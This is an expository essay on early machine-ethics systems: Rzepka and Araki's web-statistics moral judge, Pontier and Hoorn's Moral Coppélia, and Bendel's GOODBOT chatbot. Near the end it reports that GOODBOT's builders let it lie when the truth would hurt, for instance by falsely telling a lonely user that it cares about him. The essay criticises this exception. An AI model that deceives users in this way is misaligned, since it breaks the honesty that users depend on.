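The idea began when Rzepka and Araki tried to give a chatbot the personality of the average Japanese internet user, whom they called "Mr. Internet", instead of writing one by hand. He would wear jeans and like beer if most users did. Computing this average proved harder than they expected, but they kept the principle. In *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics*, Rzepka and Araki (2005) proposed average opinion as a "safety valve" for talking agents and household robots. They argued that most people behave ethically without studying ethics, just as they speak without studying grammar. Asimov's first law would not help a kitchen robot, because the robot could not identify harm. They asked whether it might be safer to have machines "imitating millions not few".

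The first of their measures, Positiveness, estimates how people feel about something. The program counts how often people write that they liked, loved, disliked or hated it, and gives the two stronger words 30 per cent more weight. The printed formula is

Positiveness = (disliked + 1.3 × hated) / (liked + 1.3 × loved)

The counts in this table are invented.

| Search phrase | Liked | Loved | Disliked | Hated | Formula as printed | Formula turned over |
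|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | 500 | 200 | 80 | 40 | 0.17 | 5.76 |
| Warm beer | 20 | 5 | 60 | 30 | 3.74 | 0.27 |

As printed, the formula makes warm beer far more "positive" than beer. Rzepka and Araki write that most Japanese people like beer but complain about warm beer, and they treat a low value as a bad sign. They must have swapped the numerator and denominator when they wrote the formula down. Inverting the fraction gives the values their text implies. Either version breaks down for rare phrases, because the denominator can be zero.

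Usualness measures how often a combination of words occurs, and the program treats a combination that occurs nowhere as abnormal. This could make a robot ignore strange ideas, since the Web had about 41 times as much on what to do after cutting a finger as on what to do when ruling the world. But Rzepka and Araki also had the much larger aim of using Usualness to let a machine distinguish what is correct from what is wrong.

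The program would also search for Japanese "if" phrases to find out what tends to follow an act, and assemble common sequences of events into scripts. Escaping, for example, is neutral by itself but becomes negative as part of a robbery.

A robot could combine these abilities to help its user. If the user said he was cold, it would check that being cold is unpleasant, look up what people usually do about it and suggest something it could do. When he was out, it would have to decide alone. Rzepka and Araki planned to test this in a simulated flat with an intruder, and expected the robot to call the emergency services.

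They admitted that the majority might not always be right. Their example was the exact height of Mount Everest, which few people know. They considered such errors harmless because errors of this kind don't affect everyday life. But some common errors do affect it. If the user burned his hand, a robot that looked up what people usually do might bring him butter, a popular remedy that can make a burn worse.

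### Kohlberg's stages as a word list

*The First Challenge to Discover Morality Level In Text Utterances* (Rzepka, Masui and Araki, 2009) describes an early program that took an actor, an object and an action as input. To decide whether the actor was a person, the program searched for statements that the actor had lied. This test correctly identified 60 per cent of humans. The program then collected what people wrote after the act, including emotion words and phrases such as "not allowed". The aim was to simulate common ethical behaviour without analysing why the majority was right.

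Radoslaw Komuda, from the theology faculty of Nicolaus Copernicus University in Poland, then worked with the Hokkaido researchers on a fuller agent. In *Machine Moral Development* (2010), Komuda, Ptaszynski and colleagues started from the idea that conscience is largely a matter of anticipating what other people will think. They reused Shi's search method and Nakamura's emotion lexicon, in a version with about 2,100 expressions.

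An emotion word can show that an act upset somebody, but not that anyone blamed the person who did it. Komuda and colleagues therefore added a second lexicon, inspired by the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who proposed that people's moral thinking develops in six stages. They first try to avoid punishment, then pursue their own interests, seek approval, uphold law and order, respect a social contract and finally follow universal principles.

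| Good consequence | Phrases | Bad consequence | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 18 | Reprimand | 33 |
| Award | 25 | Penalty | 15 |
| Society's approval | 8 | Society's disapproval | 8 |
| Legal | 8 | Illegal | 8 |
| Forgivable | 6 | Unforgivable | 5 |

Rzepka and Araki acknowledge in *Possible Usage of Sentiment Analysis for Calculating Vectors of Felific Calculus* that these 134 phrases mostly represent the earlier stages. Kohlberg thought children start by judging an act by its punishment, and Komuda and colleagues illustrate how this can go wrong. A boy's parents keep him indoors for a day after he kills his hamster, but for a week after he eats sweets too close to a meal, so he concludes that eating the sweets was worse. Their program draws the same kind of inference from other people's punishments. Averaging over many families would remove the effect of eccentric parents, but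 it would not correct a mistake that most parents make.

### "Killing 3 people" and other results

The agent ran Shi's search on Yahoo! Japan for the phrase "stealing money" and counted words from the two lexicons separately. The main emotions it found were anger and sadness, and the consequences were punishment and scolding. Komuda and colleagues tried 100 phrases, and some of the results were much less sensible.

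| Phrase | Most frequent emotions | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing money | Anger (3 of 9), sadness (2) | Penalty, reprimand |
| Flowers bloom | Joy (56 of 87) | Reward |
| Eating pork | Joy (10 of 23), excitement (7) | Agreement |
| Eating beef | Joy (14 of 48), excitement (8) | Penalty |
| Telling a lie | Joy (12 of 61), dislike (11) | Penalty |
| Deceiving somebody | Joy (12 of 37), fear (10) | Forgiven |
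| Killing a criminal | Joy (8 of 39), excitement (8) | Penalty |

"Killing 3 people" produced only five emotion words, of which two expressed anger and one expressed joy. Komuda and colleagues suggest that the joy might have come from something like a video game review, in which shooting three enemies is better than shooting two. That is quite possible, but with only five matches, one word from such a review makes up a fifth of the evidence.

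The vaguer phrase "someone has killed a man" produced 97 matches, about a third of them associated with fear. Adding detail to a phrase makes exact matches rarer, so the program finds less evidence the more fully the user describes an act. This is a flaw in a moral adviser, because details such as the number of victims often matter most.

Komuda and colleagues wanted to distinguish the person who acts, the person affected and the spectator. Their searches for "to fire somebody" and "to be fired" gave different results, with sadness the most frequent emotion only for "to be fired". But "being deceived" returned joy more often than sadness, perhaps because liars are often pleased to get away with it, so changing the verb's form does not reliably isolate the victim's feelings.

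The researchers called many of the results promising but did not score them against human judgements. They had asked a group of men aged 20 to 35 to rate twelve situations, but they left those situations out of the agent's test. The men all agreed on only about 11 per cent of the answers.

### Turning counts into verdicts

Komuda, Rzepka and Araki (2013), in *Aristotelian Approach and Shallow Search Settings for Fast Ethical Judgment*, give an exact rule for judging an act. The program ranks the three most frequent categories. If the first contains more than half of all matches, only that category counts. Otherwise, if the first two together contain more than half, both count. The act is good if two thirds of the resulting categories are positive, bad if two thirds are negative, and ambiguous in all other cases. The program gives no verdict if there are fewer than three matches.

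The five emotion words for "killing 3 people" are enough to pass that minimum. Anger accounts for 40 per cent of them and joy for 20, so both categories count and cancel each other out. On these figures alone, the rule would classify killing three people as morally ambiguous.

Yahoo's search was also too slow for conversation, so the group switched to a stored collection of Japanese blogs from the Ameba service. Rzepka and Araki (2012), in *Polarization of Consequence Expressions for an Automatic Ethical Judgment*, compared several versions of the program. With all 1,677 emotion expressions then in the lexicon, the blog search was correct 40.7 per cent of the time. When they cut the list to the 145 most frequent expressions, which removed many old literary phrases, accuracy rose to 77 per cent. The consequence lexicon alone reached 70.3 per cent.

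These percentages don't show how often the program finds nothing. In a later test on 127 acts, Rzepka and Araki report a precision of 0.78 and an F-score of 0.52 for emotional consequences, which imply a recall of about 0.39. In 2013, Komuda and colleagues preferred high precision to high recall, because a talking agent that ignores an immoral remark seems more natural than one that condemns a harmless remark. This preference is reasonable for small talk, but less so for a robot that relies on the program to avoid doing harm.

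### How the 2015 version worked

Rzepka and Araki (2015), in *Toward Artificial Ethical Learners*, set themselves a single rule: "always try to increase user's well-being but never violate common sense". The new version processed a phrase such as "steal a car" in six steps:

1. It divided the phrase into a noun, a verb and the particle that links them in Japanese.
2. It put the verb into 15 conditional forms, comparable to "if he steals a car" and "when he stole a car". It searched a blog collection of 5.5 billion words for each form and took up to 100 snippets per form.
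3. It replaced emoticons with full stops, because Japanese bloggers often end sentences with them. It also discarded sentences with explanations in brackets and sentences that were very short or very long.
4. It cut the remaining sentences into units of meaning and looked for lexicon words after the act. If a man was unhappy for years until he married, his unhappiness should not count against the marriage.
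5. It ignored a sentence if the unit with the lexicon word contained a negation, and counted identical sentences from the same blog only once.
6. It compared the numbers of positive and negative matches. An act was bad if fewer than a third were positive, good if more than two thirds were, and ambiguous in between.

The fifth step used a narrower negation filter than an earlier version, which had made the results worse by dropping every sentence that contained a negation. The narrower filter kept "nobody was angry" from counting as anger, but it could not count the sentence as a good sign.

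The verdict can depend on the limits chosen for the last step. Suppose the program finds 30 matches for an act and 11 of them, or 37 per cent, are positive. The act is ambiguous under the limits above, but bad if the ambiguous band runs from 40 to 60 per cent. Rzepka and Araki tried several bands on a larger set of acts and found the 40 to 60 per cent band slightly more accurate.

### Sixty-eight acts and seven students

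The standard for the main test came from seven Japanese students, six men and one woman, who had rated 68 acts from −5 (most immoral) to +5 (most moral). Acts with an average below −2.5 counted as bad, those above +2.5 as good, and the rest as ambiguous. The students strongly disagreed about only two acts, taking revenge and going to a love hotel.

| | Earlier version | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|
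| F-score | 0.467 | 0.445 |
| Verdicts opposite to the students' | 6 | 2 |

The new version was slightly less accurate overall but made fewer of the worst mistakes, which is a good trade for a safety device. It at least partly corrected all six of the earlier opposite verdicts and introduced two new ones. The evidence is weak, though, because Rzepka and Araki had removed lexicon entries that caused trouble in the earlier study and then retested the program on the same acts. Testing it on new acts would have shown whether the repairs worked in general.

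Their scoring could also be generous. On one measure, the program got half a point for calling an act ambiguous when the students considered it good or bad. The 2012 report, which counts 72 acts instead of 68, says the students left 30.5 per cent undecided. A program that answered "ambiguous" every time would therefore have averaged

0.305 × 1 + 0.695 × 0.5 ≈ 0.65

points per act, and would never have given an opposite verdict. Rzepka and Araki also used a strict measure without half points, which such a program could not exploit so easily.

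For larger tests, two male information science students wrote more acts and rated each other's, which produced sets of 127 and 207 acts. Each new act had only one rater, and some were odd, such as "eating a car". Rzepka and Araki used these sets mainly to choose settings. On the largest set, searching the sentence after the matching one seemed to help most.

### Preventing conception and preventing a war

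Both new cases in which the program and the students reached opposite verdicts concerned acts of prevention. For "preventing conception", most of the bloggers who mentioned consequences were describing how their pets reacted, while the students had presumably been thinking of people. The program searched for the same phrase in either case, so it could not distinguish between the two.

For "preventing a war", the program found few examples. One writer argued that to prevent wars it is not enough to tell children that war is a misery and a tragedy. The program counted "misery" and "tragedy" as bad consequences of preventing war, which decided the result. The conditional form in this sentence, *tame*, can also express a purpose, and here the writer was discussing how to prevent a war, not what happens after one is prevented.

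Rzepka and Araki suggest ignoring sentences with quotations and checking each conditional form separately. That might fix this sentence, but the problem is more general, because people who write about preventing something bad usually name it. Descriptions of treating cancer, rescuing hostages or reporting child abuse are full of words for pain and fear, so a program that counts words near an act will tend to underrate good deeds of this kind. It needs to distinguish what the act caused from what it was meant to prevent.

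"Killing a president" failed in a different way, because none of the sentences the program found contained a lexicon word. Rzepka and Araki propose searching for synonyms of "president", which would find more text. But people seldom write down what everyone already knows, such as that killing a president is wrong, so the most widely shared judgments may be the hardest to find on the Web.

### Are millions safer than a few?

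Rzepka and Araki preferred the crowd for practical reasons. A programmer who writes moral rules imposes his own views and can never finish, because people keep doing things he did not foresee. Rzepka and Araki object that GenEth, the Andersons' program, would need a great deal of expert work to cover a wide range of situations, and that SIROCCO uses a closed collection of cases. A program that searches the Web can at least try to judge any act that people write about.

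The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet also worked out a mathematical case for majorities. If 101 people judge a question independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each has a 40 per cent chance, it will be right about 2 per cent of the time. A large crowd therefore makes a common prejudice look more certain. Bloggers also copy one another, so a million posts may contain far fewer than a million independent judgements.

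Finding out which of Condorcet's two situations applies requires some way of knowing which answers are right other than counting more posts. One way is an argument that the majority has overlooked somebody's interests, but the program cannot take such an argument into account.

The method doesn't measure majority opinion very directly either, because it counts what happens after an act and how people feel about it. In 1955 Rosa Parks refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger in Montgomery, Alabama, and the police arrested her and a court fined her. The consequence lexicon would have counted the arrest and the fine as evidence that she had done wrong, although they show that the law was unjust.

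The people who write blogs are also only part of society. In *Experience of Crowds as a Guarantee for Safe Artificial Self*, Rzepka and Araki (2014) point out that Japanese bloggers are usually anonymous and seem to state their opinions openly, but concede that the average blogger may not represent the whole society. Blogs are not written by small children or by those harmed in some of the acts being judged, such as the animals in "eating beef" and the victims in "killing 3 people". The test could not expose such gaps well because its seven raters were young, educated and mostly male.

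How often something appears on the Web is also a poor guide to how often it happens, because people write about crashes more readily than about getting home safely. Even an accurate count wouldn't show whether an act is right. An act can be rare because it is unusually good, such as giving a kidney to a stranger, and a wrong act can be common, such as cheating a little on one's taxes. Knowing how common an act is may help a robot notice that a request is unusual, but not decide whether that is a reason to refuse.

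The method still relies partly on the judgment of a few people. Somebody decided that awards count as good and illegality as bad, and chose the words for each list, although Rzepka and Araki wrote in 2012 that the method requires no programming of moral rules. The program applies a general standard to new acts, so it comes closer to Moor's explicit ethical agents than ML-Ask did. But its standard concerns which words follow an act in writing, and the program doesn't weigh reasons for and against the act.

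Rzepka and Araki's claim is most convincing when they use the crowd's judgement to keep the program from acting. They say the program adopts that judgement when more than two thirds agree and avoids acting when opinions are more divided. A robot with this restriction would be unlikely to do anything that most people find horrifying. But it might also fail to break a car window to rescue a child from the heat, because people who write about broken car windows are usually upset.

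Whether millions of people writing on the Web make better guides than a few experts also depends on the question. In one of the 2014 examples, the user of a robot vacuum cleaner says, "Baby is sleeping!" Parents who write about noise and babies probably know more about this than a panel of ethicists. But they know less than the ethicists about whether a doctor should accept a patient's refusal of chemotherapy, and a search would find few descriptions close enough to the patient's situation.

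### An automatic therapist

Rzepka and Araki also wanted to apply the method to therapy, which ELIZA had only imitated. In *Eliza fifty years later* (2015), they proposed a machine therapist that would draw on thousands of people's experiences. It would look up how people typically feel after an event and what tends to happen before and after an act, then use the results to produce an empathic reply. They expected it to be more convincing and effective than a program that analyses single keywords.

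Rzepka and Araki argue that a machine can borrow experiences, since much of what people know comes from other people, books and television. This partly answers Weizenbaum, who thought that a helper must share the patient's experience. A therapist who has never been divorced can learn a good deal from divorced patients, but a program that counts emotion words retains much less of their stories.

The average can also be wrong for the patient. Suppose a woman tells the therapist that she wants to leave her job, and most people who write about leaving a job are relieved. She may have debts that they did not have, or the job may keep her from being alone all day. Rzepka and Araki recognised this problem and proposed adding a utility calculation to estimate the best outcome for the particular user. To apply the likely consequences supplied by the crowd to her case, the program would need to ask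 about her debts and her loneliness, and to identify them as relevant.

### Replies and work across cultures

Rzepka and Araki raised several of these objections themselves. In 2014 they asked whether most of us are really correct, and mentioned that groups can do worse than individuals when a charismatic person influences them. As a remedy, they planned to check the crowd's beliefs against reliable sources such as highly cited research papers. In 2015 they added legal documents and blogs in other languages.

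Research papers could correct the advice to put butter on a burn, but they could not settle whether lying to protect a friend is wrong. Checking against the law would have made the verdict on Rosa Parks worse. The plan also returns some authority to the experts whom the crowd was supposed to replace, though this seems a sensible concession.

Comparing languages is more promising for moral questions, because it can show that a judgement that seems obvious is specific to one culture. Rzepka, Li and Araki (2018), in *First Trials with Culture-Dependent Moral Commonsense Acquisition*, began extending the Japanese system to English and Chinese and discussed whether machines could acquire universal ethical rules. They also invited other researchers to discuss values such as tolerance, which they thought advanced machines should probably adopt. Since a majority of people may well be intolerant,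 a machine required to be tolerant would be following a principle regardless of how many people agreed with it.

Later researchers replaced phrase searches with trained language models but still had to choose whose judgement to use. *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change* (2024) defines commonsense morality as the standards that most people in a community intuitively accept, and discusses the verdicts of Delphi, a later program for judging everyday acts, as an example of how these standards depend on culture. In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), Masashi Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki proposed combining models based on normative ethical theories, whereas Rzepka and Araki had originally planned to copy the majority without asking why it was right.

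In 2026, Takeshita and Rzepka published *JETHICS*, a set of about 78,000 Japanese examples for testing how well language models understand ethics. They paid people to write the examples in Japanese instead of translating an English collection, because some norms differ. For example, a kiss on the cheek is an acceptable greeting in many Western countries but not in Japan. Three or four other people checked each example, and the majority decided whether to keep it.

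This method still relies on majorities, but people judge directly whether an act is acceptable, so a gamer's joy cannot count in favour of killing. Takeshita and Rzepka also make a weaker claim for the result than the one in the 2005 proposal. They write that their labels do not necessarily show which acts are morally right, and that even if the agreement of a whole society could make an act right, three or four people would not be enough to establish it.

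## Moral Coppélia: adding emotion to a calculation of duties

In *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, Pontier and Hoorn (2012) object to Rzepka and Araki's method because a program that learns from the average Web user also learns that user's faults. Pontier and Hoorn, both at VU University Amsterdam, instead took their standards from medical ethicists, as MedEthEx had done, but weighed the duties by simple arithmetic. They and their colleagues then combined this calculation with a model of emotion to create Moral Coppélia, which could imitate human choices that the duties alone did not reproduce, including some that would be undesirable in a machine.

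### Three goals and their weights

The moral reasoner treats each duty as a goal with a weight. Respecting the patient's autonomy has a weight of 1, avoiding harm 0.74 and doing good 0.52. For each possible action, somebody enters a belief between −1 and 1 about how far it serves each goal. The program then calculates

morality of an action = sum of (belief that it serves a goal × weight of the goal)

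and picks the action with the highest total.

In one test case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an otherwise fatal infection, because he has an irrational fear of medicines. The ethicists Buchanan and Brock think the health worker should try again to persuade him. The program's totals agree:

Try again: (−0.5 × 1) + (1 × 0.74) + (1 × 0.52) = 0.76

Accept: (0.5 × 1) + (−1 × 0.74) + (−1 × 0.52) = −0.76

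For the religious patient from MedEthEx's training cases, the ethicists chose to accept the refusal. Acceptance now scores the full 1 for autonomy, but its total is only −0.26, which is lower than the total for trying again. Pontier and Hoorn therefore added a rule that gives 2 extra points to any action with the maximum value for autonomy. This raises the total for accepting to 1.74.

With this rule, the program reached the ethicists' verdict in all six cases they tried. (The totals below follow from the published weights. Some of the printed ones differ by a few hundredths, which changes no verdict.)

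| Reason for refusing | What the treatment offers | Try again | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrational fear | Survival | 0.76 | −0.76 |
| Religious beliefs | Survival | 0.76 | 1.74 |
| Religious beliefs | Protection from mild complications | 0.13 | 2.37 |
| False rumours | Relief from some symptoms of a virus | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| Denial of having cancer | A few more months of life | 0.13 | −0.13 |
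| Depression | Removal of a large facial growth | 0.02 | −0.02 |

### Were the weights chosen to fit?

Pontier and Hoorn took the order of the weights from the Andersons' principle, which puts autonomy first and avoiding harm ahead of doing good. They don't explain why they chose the values 0.74 and 0.52, and they didn't set aside any cases for a separate test. Four of the six cases came from MedEthEx's training set.

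The answer in the facial surgery case is the closest to changing. If doing good had a weight of 0.49 instead of 0.52, the program would accept the refusal, contradicting the ethicists' judgment. With the extra rule in place, the program gets all six cases right as long as the weight for doing good is between 0.5 and 1 and the weights for avoiding harm and doing good add up to between 1 and 1.75. Weights of 0.5 for avoiding harm and 0.9 for doing good would work, although they reverse the order that the Andersons' principle requires. Six correct answers therefore can't show that the program gives harm and benefit the right priority.

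A seventh case shows that it sometimes doesn't. Suppose a hiker refuses to have a small cut cleaned because she wrongly believes that disinfectant is poisonous. Cleaning the cut may prevent a minor infection but won't otherwise improve her life. On the scale that the program uses for mild harm, the totals are

Try again: −0.5 + (0.5 × 0.74) = −0.13

Accept: 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.74) = 0.13

The program accepts her refusal, but under the Andersons' principle it should try again, because her decision is doubtful and some harm is at stake. Raising the weight for harm to 1, the highest the model allows, would only make the two options tie.

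The 2-point rule is the clearest sign of fitting. Pontier and Hoorn admit that they needed it to match the experts on the religious patient, and that this bears out the Andersons' objection to fixed weights. They reply that the program matches the experts on the other five cases without it. They also suggest that most laymen might question a refusal of life-saving medicine, and that nobody would call them inhuman for it. This is a fair defence of the program as a model of ordinary people, but a poor defence of a program meant to behave better than they do.

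The rule also makes the recommendation depend on a tiny difference. If somebody rates accepting the religious patient's refusal at 0.99 for autonomy instead of 1, the bonus disappears, the total drops from 1.74 to −0.27, and the program recommends trying again. Pontier and Hoorn wonder whether such a patient might be under pressure from a religious leader, and a doctor with the same slight doubt would get the opposite advice on a life-or-death decision.

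They raise a further difficulty about euthanasia. A fully autonomous request to die would have the same three values as the religious patient's refusal, yet many countries forbid active euthanasia. The three values do not capture the difference between letting a patient refuse treatment and killing him at his request.

### An agent on a speed date

The emotional half of the later program, Silicon Coppélia, was a model for agents that meet people. It combines three earlier models, which dealt with how people respond to fictional characters, how they cope with events and how they regulate their emotions. The agent repeats three steps:

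1. It forms an impression of the person as good or bad, helpful or obstructive, beautiful or ugly, and realistic or unrealistic.
2. It compares this impression with its own goals and estimates how useful each possible action would be.
3. It works out how involved with the person and how distant from the person it is, and chooses an action.

The model also calculates emotions. Hope and fear depend on how likely a goal is, joy and distress on whether the agent achieves it, and anger on whether the agent holds the other person responsible for a failure. The OCC model requires a blameworthy act for anger, but this one requires only a blocked goal and someone to hold responsible. The first step includes an impression called "Ethics", which is only the agent's opinion of the other person and does not limit what the agent itself may do.

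To choose a reply, the agent looks for one that is useful, about as positive as its involvement and about as negative as its distance. Suppose its involvement is 0.7 and its distance 0.3. A remark that the date is going badly, with a positivity of 0.2 and a negativity of 0.9, is a poor match:

Positive side: 1 − |0.2 − 0.7| = 0.5

Negative side: 1 − |0.9 − 0.3| = 0.4

A compliment with a positivity of 0.8 and a negativity of 0.2 scores 0.9 on both sides. The agent would choose the compliment unless the complaint were much more useful to it.

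In *How Women Think Robots Perceive Them*, Pontier and Hoorn tested the model with 54 heterosexual female students. Each had a speed date of about ten minutes with Tom, an animated man with a synthesized voice. Silicon Coppélia controlled Tom for 27 of the students, one person controlled him for 22, and another person for the remaining 5. The students had to choose their replies from a menu, as did the software or person controlling Tom.

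The researchers expected the menus to make Tom seem like a robot, so they told all the students that he was one. The students answered questions about what he felt and what he thought of them, rather than guessing whether he was a person or a machine. Their answers did not differ significantly whether Tom was software or a person. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated his joy and hope at about 3 and his fear, sadness and anger at about 1.

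With 27 students on each side, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. A later analysis of the same data gave better support, because a statistical model that assumed one pattern of perceptions and feelings for both versions of Tom fitted the answers better than a model that allowed two. But the menus kept the human controllers from doing what people do best, such as picking up on a joke. Pontier and Hoorn claim only that their model can make agents believable "on the surface level of emotion expression", which the results support.

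Tom's goals included being honest as well as getting a date, but nobody examined what he did when a lie would have improved his chances, so the experiment did not test his morals.

### The trolley and the footbridge

Silicon Coppélia computes an action's usefulness in the same way as the moral reasoner computes its morality, by multiplying beliefs by weights, so the two were easy to join. The 2014 version, which Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, in *Moral Coppélia*, describe, adds three terms:

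expected satisfaction = w₁ × morality + w₂ × usefulness to the agent + w₃ × expected emotional state

The last term runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the closer an action is expected to bring the agent to its desired emotions.

The group tested the combination of duties and emotion on two well-known dilemmas. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody throws a switch that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people would throw the switch. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path, and most people would not push him.

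The moral reasoner counts one death against five in both dilemmas, so it gives the same answer to each. An example with invented numbers shows how the emotional term can make the answers differ. The example weights morality and emotion at 0.5 each and leaves out the agent's own interests.

| Action | Morality | Expected emotional state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
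| Leave the switch alone | 0 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Push the stranger | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Leave the stranger alone | 0 | 0.6 | 0.30 |

The agent throws the switch but does not push the stranger, as most people would.

The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues had suggested that people find the thought of pushing someone to their death more upsetting than that of hitting a switch. Pontier and colleagues put the difference down to distance, since the stranger on the bridge is close by and the people on the tracks are far away. PsyPost's *physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* covers a study by Federica Alfeo and colleagues that tried to separate the two explanations. Distance did affect people's choices, which supports the explanation from Pontier and colleagues but doesn't rule out Greene's.

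Pontier and colleagues go further and conclude that rational principles alone cannot explain why people treat the dilemmas differently. Many philosophers would disagree, because the footbridge plan depends on using the stranger's body, whereas the switch would still save the five if the man on the side track jumped clear. Someone encoding the dilemmas who thought this wronged the stranger could enter the push as a grave violation of his autonomy, the goal with the greatest weight. The duties alone might then separate the cases. The simulation shows that emotion is one way to reproduce the human pattern, but it was needed only because somebody had encoded the two acts as morally equal.

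### Two kinds of autonomy

The 2014 paper also replaced the single number for autonomy with two. Negative autonomy is freedom from interference, a weighted sum of physical integrity, mental integrity and privacy. Positive autonomy is the ability to make a considered choice:

positive autonomy = information × cognitive functioning × reflection

autonomy = positive autonomy × negative autonomy

All of these values lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a man with a severe drinking problem knows the risks (0.9) but can't think clearly (0.5) and rarely reflects on what he wants (0.4). His positive autonomy is 0.18, and his overall autonomy is no higher even if no one interferes with him. Compulsory treatment might raise the three figures to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. His positive autonomy would then be about 0.65, and so would his overall autonomy once he was free to go home. A program that looked far enough ahead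 could therefore recommend restricting his freedom now to increase his autonomy later. Pontier and colleagues report that its decisions in medical cases agreed with those of Dutch judges, who sometimes reasoned this way.

The group insists that positive autonomy is distinct from the patient's health. If a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion after careful thought, her reflection counts in favour of the refusal. But multiplying the scores makes nearly everyone look less than autonomous. A woman who scores 0.8 each for information, thinking and reflection gets a total of 0.51, which gives her refusal much less weight against the doctor's view of her interests. Isaiah Berlin, whose distinction between negative and positive liberty the group borrowed, warned that the positive kind could be used to excuse coercing people in the name of their true wishes.

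### Predicting 153 people's choices

The group also added personality. They used Honesty-Humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness and lack of greed, to set the weight of morality for each person, and split the remaining weight between calculation and emotion. This division comes from criminology. In *Rational Misbehavior?*, two of the co-authors, van Gelder and de Vries, used scenarios about illegal downloading and insurance fraud to test whether self-control and morality affect criminal choices through a "cool" calculating mode and a "hot" emotional one.

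To test the combined model, the researchers asked 153 people to read four scenarios and estimate how likely they were to commit the crime. Participants also rated the risk and how bad they would feel, and the researchers measured their Honesty-Humility. The researchers then created a simulated counterpart for each participant, adjusted the model's settings to fit the first half of the sample, and used the same settings to predict the choices of the second half. The full model predicted the second half's choices better than versions that used only the moral, only the rational or only the emotional factors.

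This is a sounder test than the six medical cases, because a model with more settings can nearly always be made to fit old data more closely but has no automatic advantage with new people. Pontier and colleagues call the prediction error relatively low but give no figure, so it is unclear how much better the full model did. The participants also reported what they thought they would do, and the predictions relied on their own ratings of risk and feeling. This made the task much easier than predicting real crimes from a description of the situation.

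### Predicting choices and improving them

Success at predicting criminal choices is no evidence that Moral Coppélia gives good moral advice. Suppose a thief steals a man's camera, and the man is tempted to add a lens he never owned to the insurance claim. If he cares little about honesty, a program designed to predict his choice should give morality a low weight, and its prediction will be right when he cheats. A program designed to advise him should not use that weight, because his indifference to honesty needs correcting.

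Pontier and colleagues describe purely rational models as prescriptions for ethics committees rather than accounts of how people behave, and they doubt that average conduct is a guide to exemplary conduct. The same doubt applies to their own model once they tune it to people's choices. Yet they also present the model as a "moral stop button" for future personal assistants and care robots, where it would have to prevent bad choices.

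In the footbridge case, emotion might improve the verdict. Pontier and Hoorn argue that a person who lacked the intuition against killing one to save five would probably find killing more acceptable elsewhere, so the intuition may save lives in the long run. This is a good reason to keep the intuition, but the model's emotional term does not represent that reason. If the stranger stood on a distant bridge and the agent could drop him onto the track through a remote-controlled trapdoor, an aversion based on closeness would fade and the model might recommend killing him, even though the long-run danger of making killing more acceptable would be just as great.

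Closeness can also make an agent unfair. Pontier and colleagues imagine a nurse who must choose between one patient who needs the toilet and five who need feeding. Helping the five seems right unless the one patient is the nurse's young daughter. People will forgive a parent for going to her daughter first, but a care robot that favoured the patients it was most involved with would neglect the rest. In 2012, Pontier and Hoorn had expected machines to do better than people because they could be impartial.

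They still had a reason to want emotion in a care robot. They cite Joan Tronto's view that care is good only when it is personal, and a robot that spoke to every patient in the same way would be a poor carer. But a robot can adapt its manner to the patient without changing its decision. It could use the duties to decide whether to ask the frightened patient about his antibiotic again, and the emotion model to choose a gentle way to ask.

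Pontier and Hoorn propose something like this for medical advice, where they want a strict code and would let the moral reasoner make the final decision. For companion robots and virtual characters, they suggest giving morality less weight, because audiences enjoy naughty characters and may find perfect ones boring. That works for a villain in a game, but a lonely patient who relies on a companion robot needs honest treatment as much as one who consults a medical adviser.

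Prediction could still help improve people's behaviour if the program kept the two calculations apart. Pontier and colleagues hope that a moral reasoner might become the "better half" of a potential offender. Such a program could use the full model to predict that the man with the stolen camera would probably cheat, then use the duties alone to advise him against it. The formula for expected satisfaction instead adds everything into one total, so a strong enough feeling can outweigh a duty. In one illustration, an agent believes that shoplifting will bring it excitement with a value of 0.6, and if it wants excitement, the formula counts that in favour of stealing.

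## GOODBOT and its successors: chatbots with moral rules

In 2012 a student working for Oliver Bendel, a professor at the FHNW School of Business in Switzerland, typed sentences such as "I want to kill myself" into several chatbots. According to Bendel's *Chatbots als Artefakte der Maschinenethik*, some replied that the subject did not interest them, while others kept returning to the topic they were built for. Bendel imagined a troubled young person getting such answers and designed GOODBOT to respond better. It added up points for signs of distress and, once the total was high enough, told the user where to find human help, whereas Moral Coppélia weighed duties and calculated emotions.

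### Seven rules and their conflicts

Bendel (2013) published seven rules for GOODBOT in a Swiss business magazine before anyone had built it. He thought machine ethics had concentrated on what machines do and neglected what they say.

| GOODBOT's rule | Bendel's reason |
|---|---|
| Makes clear that it is a machine | Users should not slip into an illusory world |
| Takes the user's problems seriously and helps where it can | The conversation must never make things worse |
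| Does not hurt the user by its appearance, gestures or words | Mocking a user's name, for example, could do harm |
| Does not lie, or makes clear that it is lying | The user has to be able to trust it |
| Is not a moralist and enjoys "cyber-hedonism" | It should be witty company |
| Is not a snitch and does not evaluate conversations | Users should be safe and feel safe |
| Brings the user back to reality after some time | People can spend too long in a virtual world |

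Bendel called this a first draft and pointed out that the second and seventh rules can conflict. If the seventh rule would end the chat while a user is discussing a serious problem, the second rule should take over.

Three students built the program in 2013 and early 2014, and had to change two of the rules. Bendel's 2016 Heise article, *The GOODBOT Project*, explains that the students allowed GOODBOT to lie when the truth would hurt the user. Suppose a lonely user asks whether GOODBOT cares about him. The honest answer might hurt, so the exception seems to permit a false "yes", which would undermine the first rule's protection against illusions.

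The students also allowed GOODBOT to evaluate conversations to improve its statements and questions. They needed this exception because a program can't notice that a user is in trouble without evaluating what they write. But the exception is wide, because a company could claim that almost any record of a conversation helps to improve the replies.

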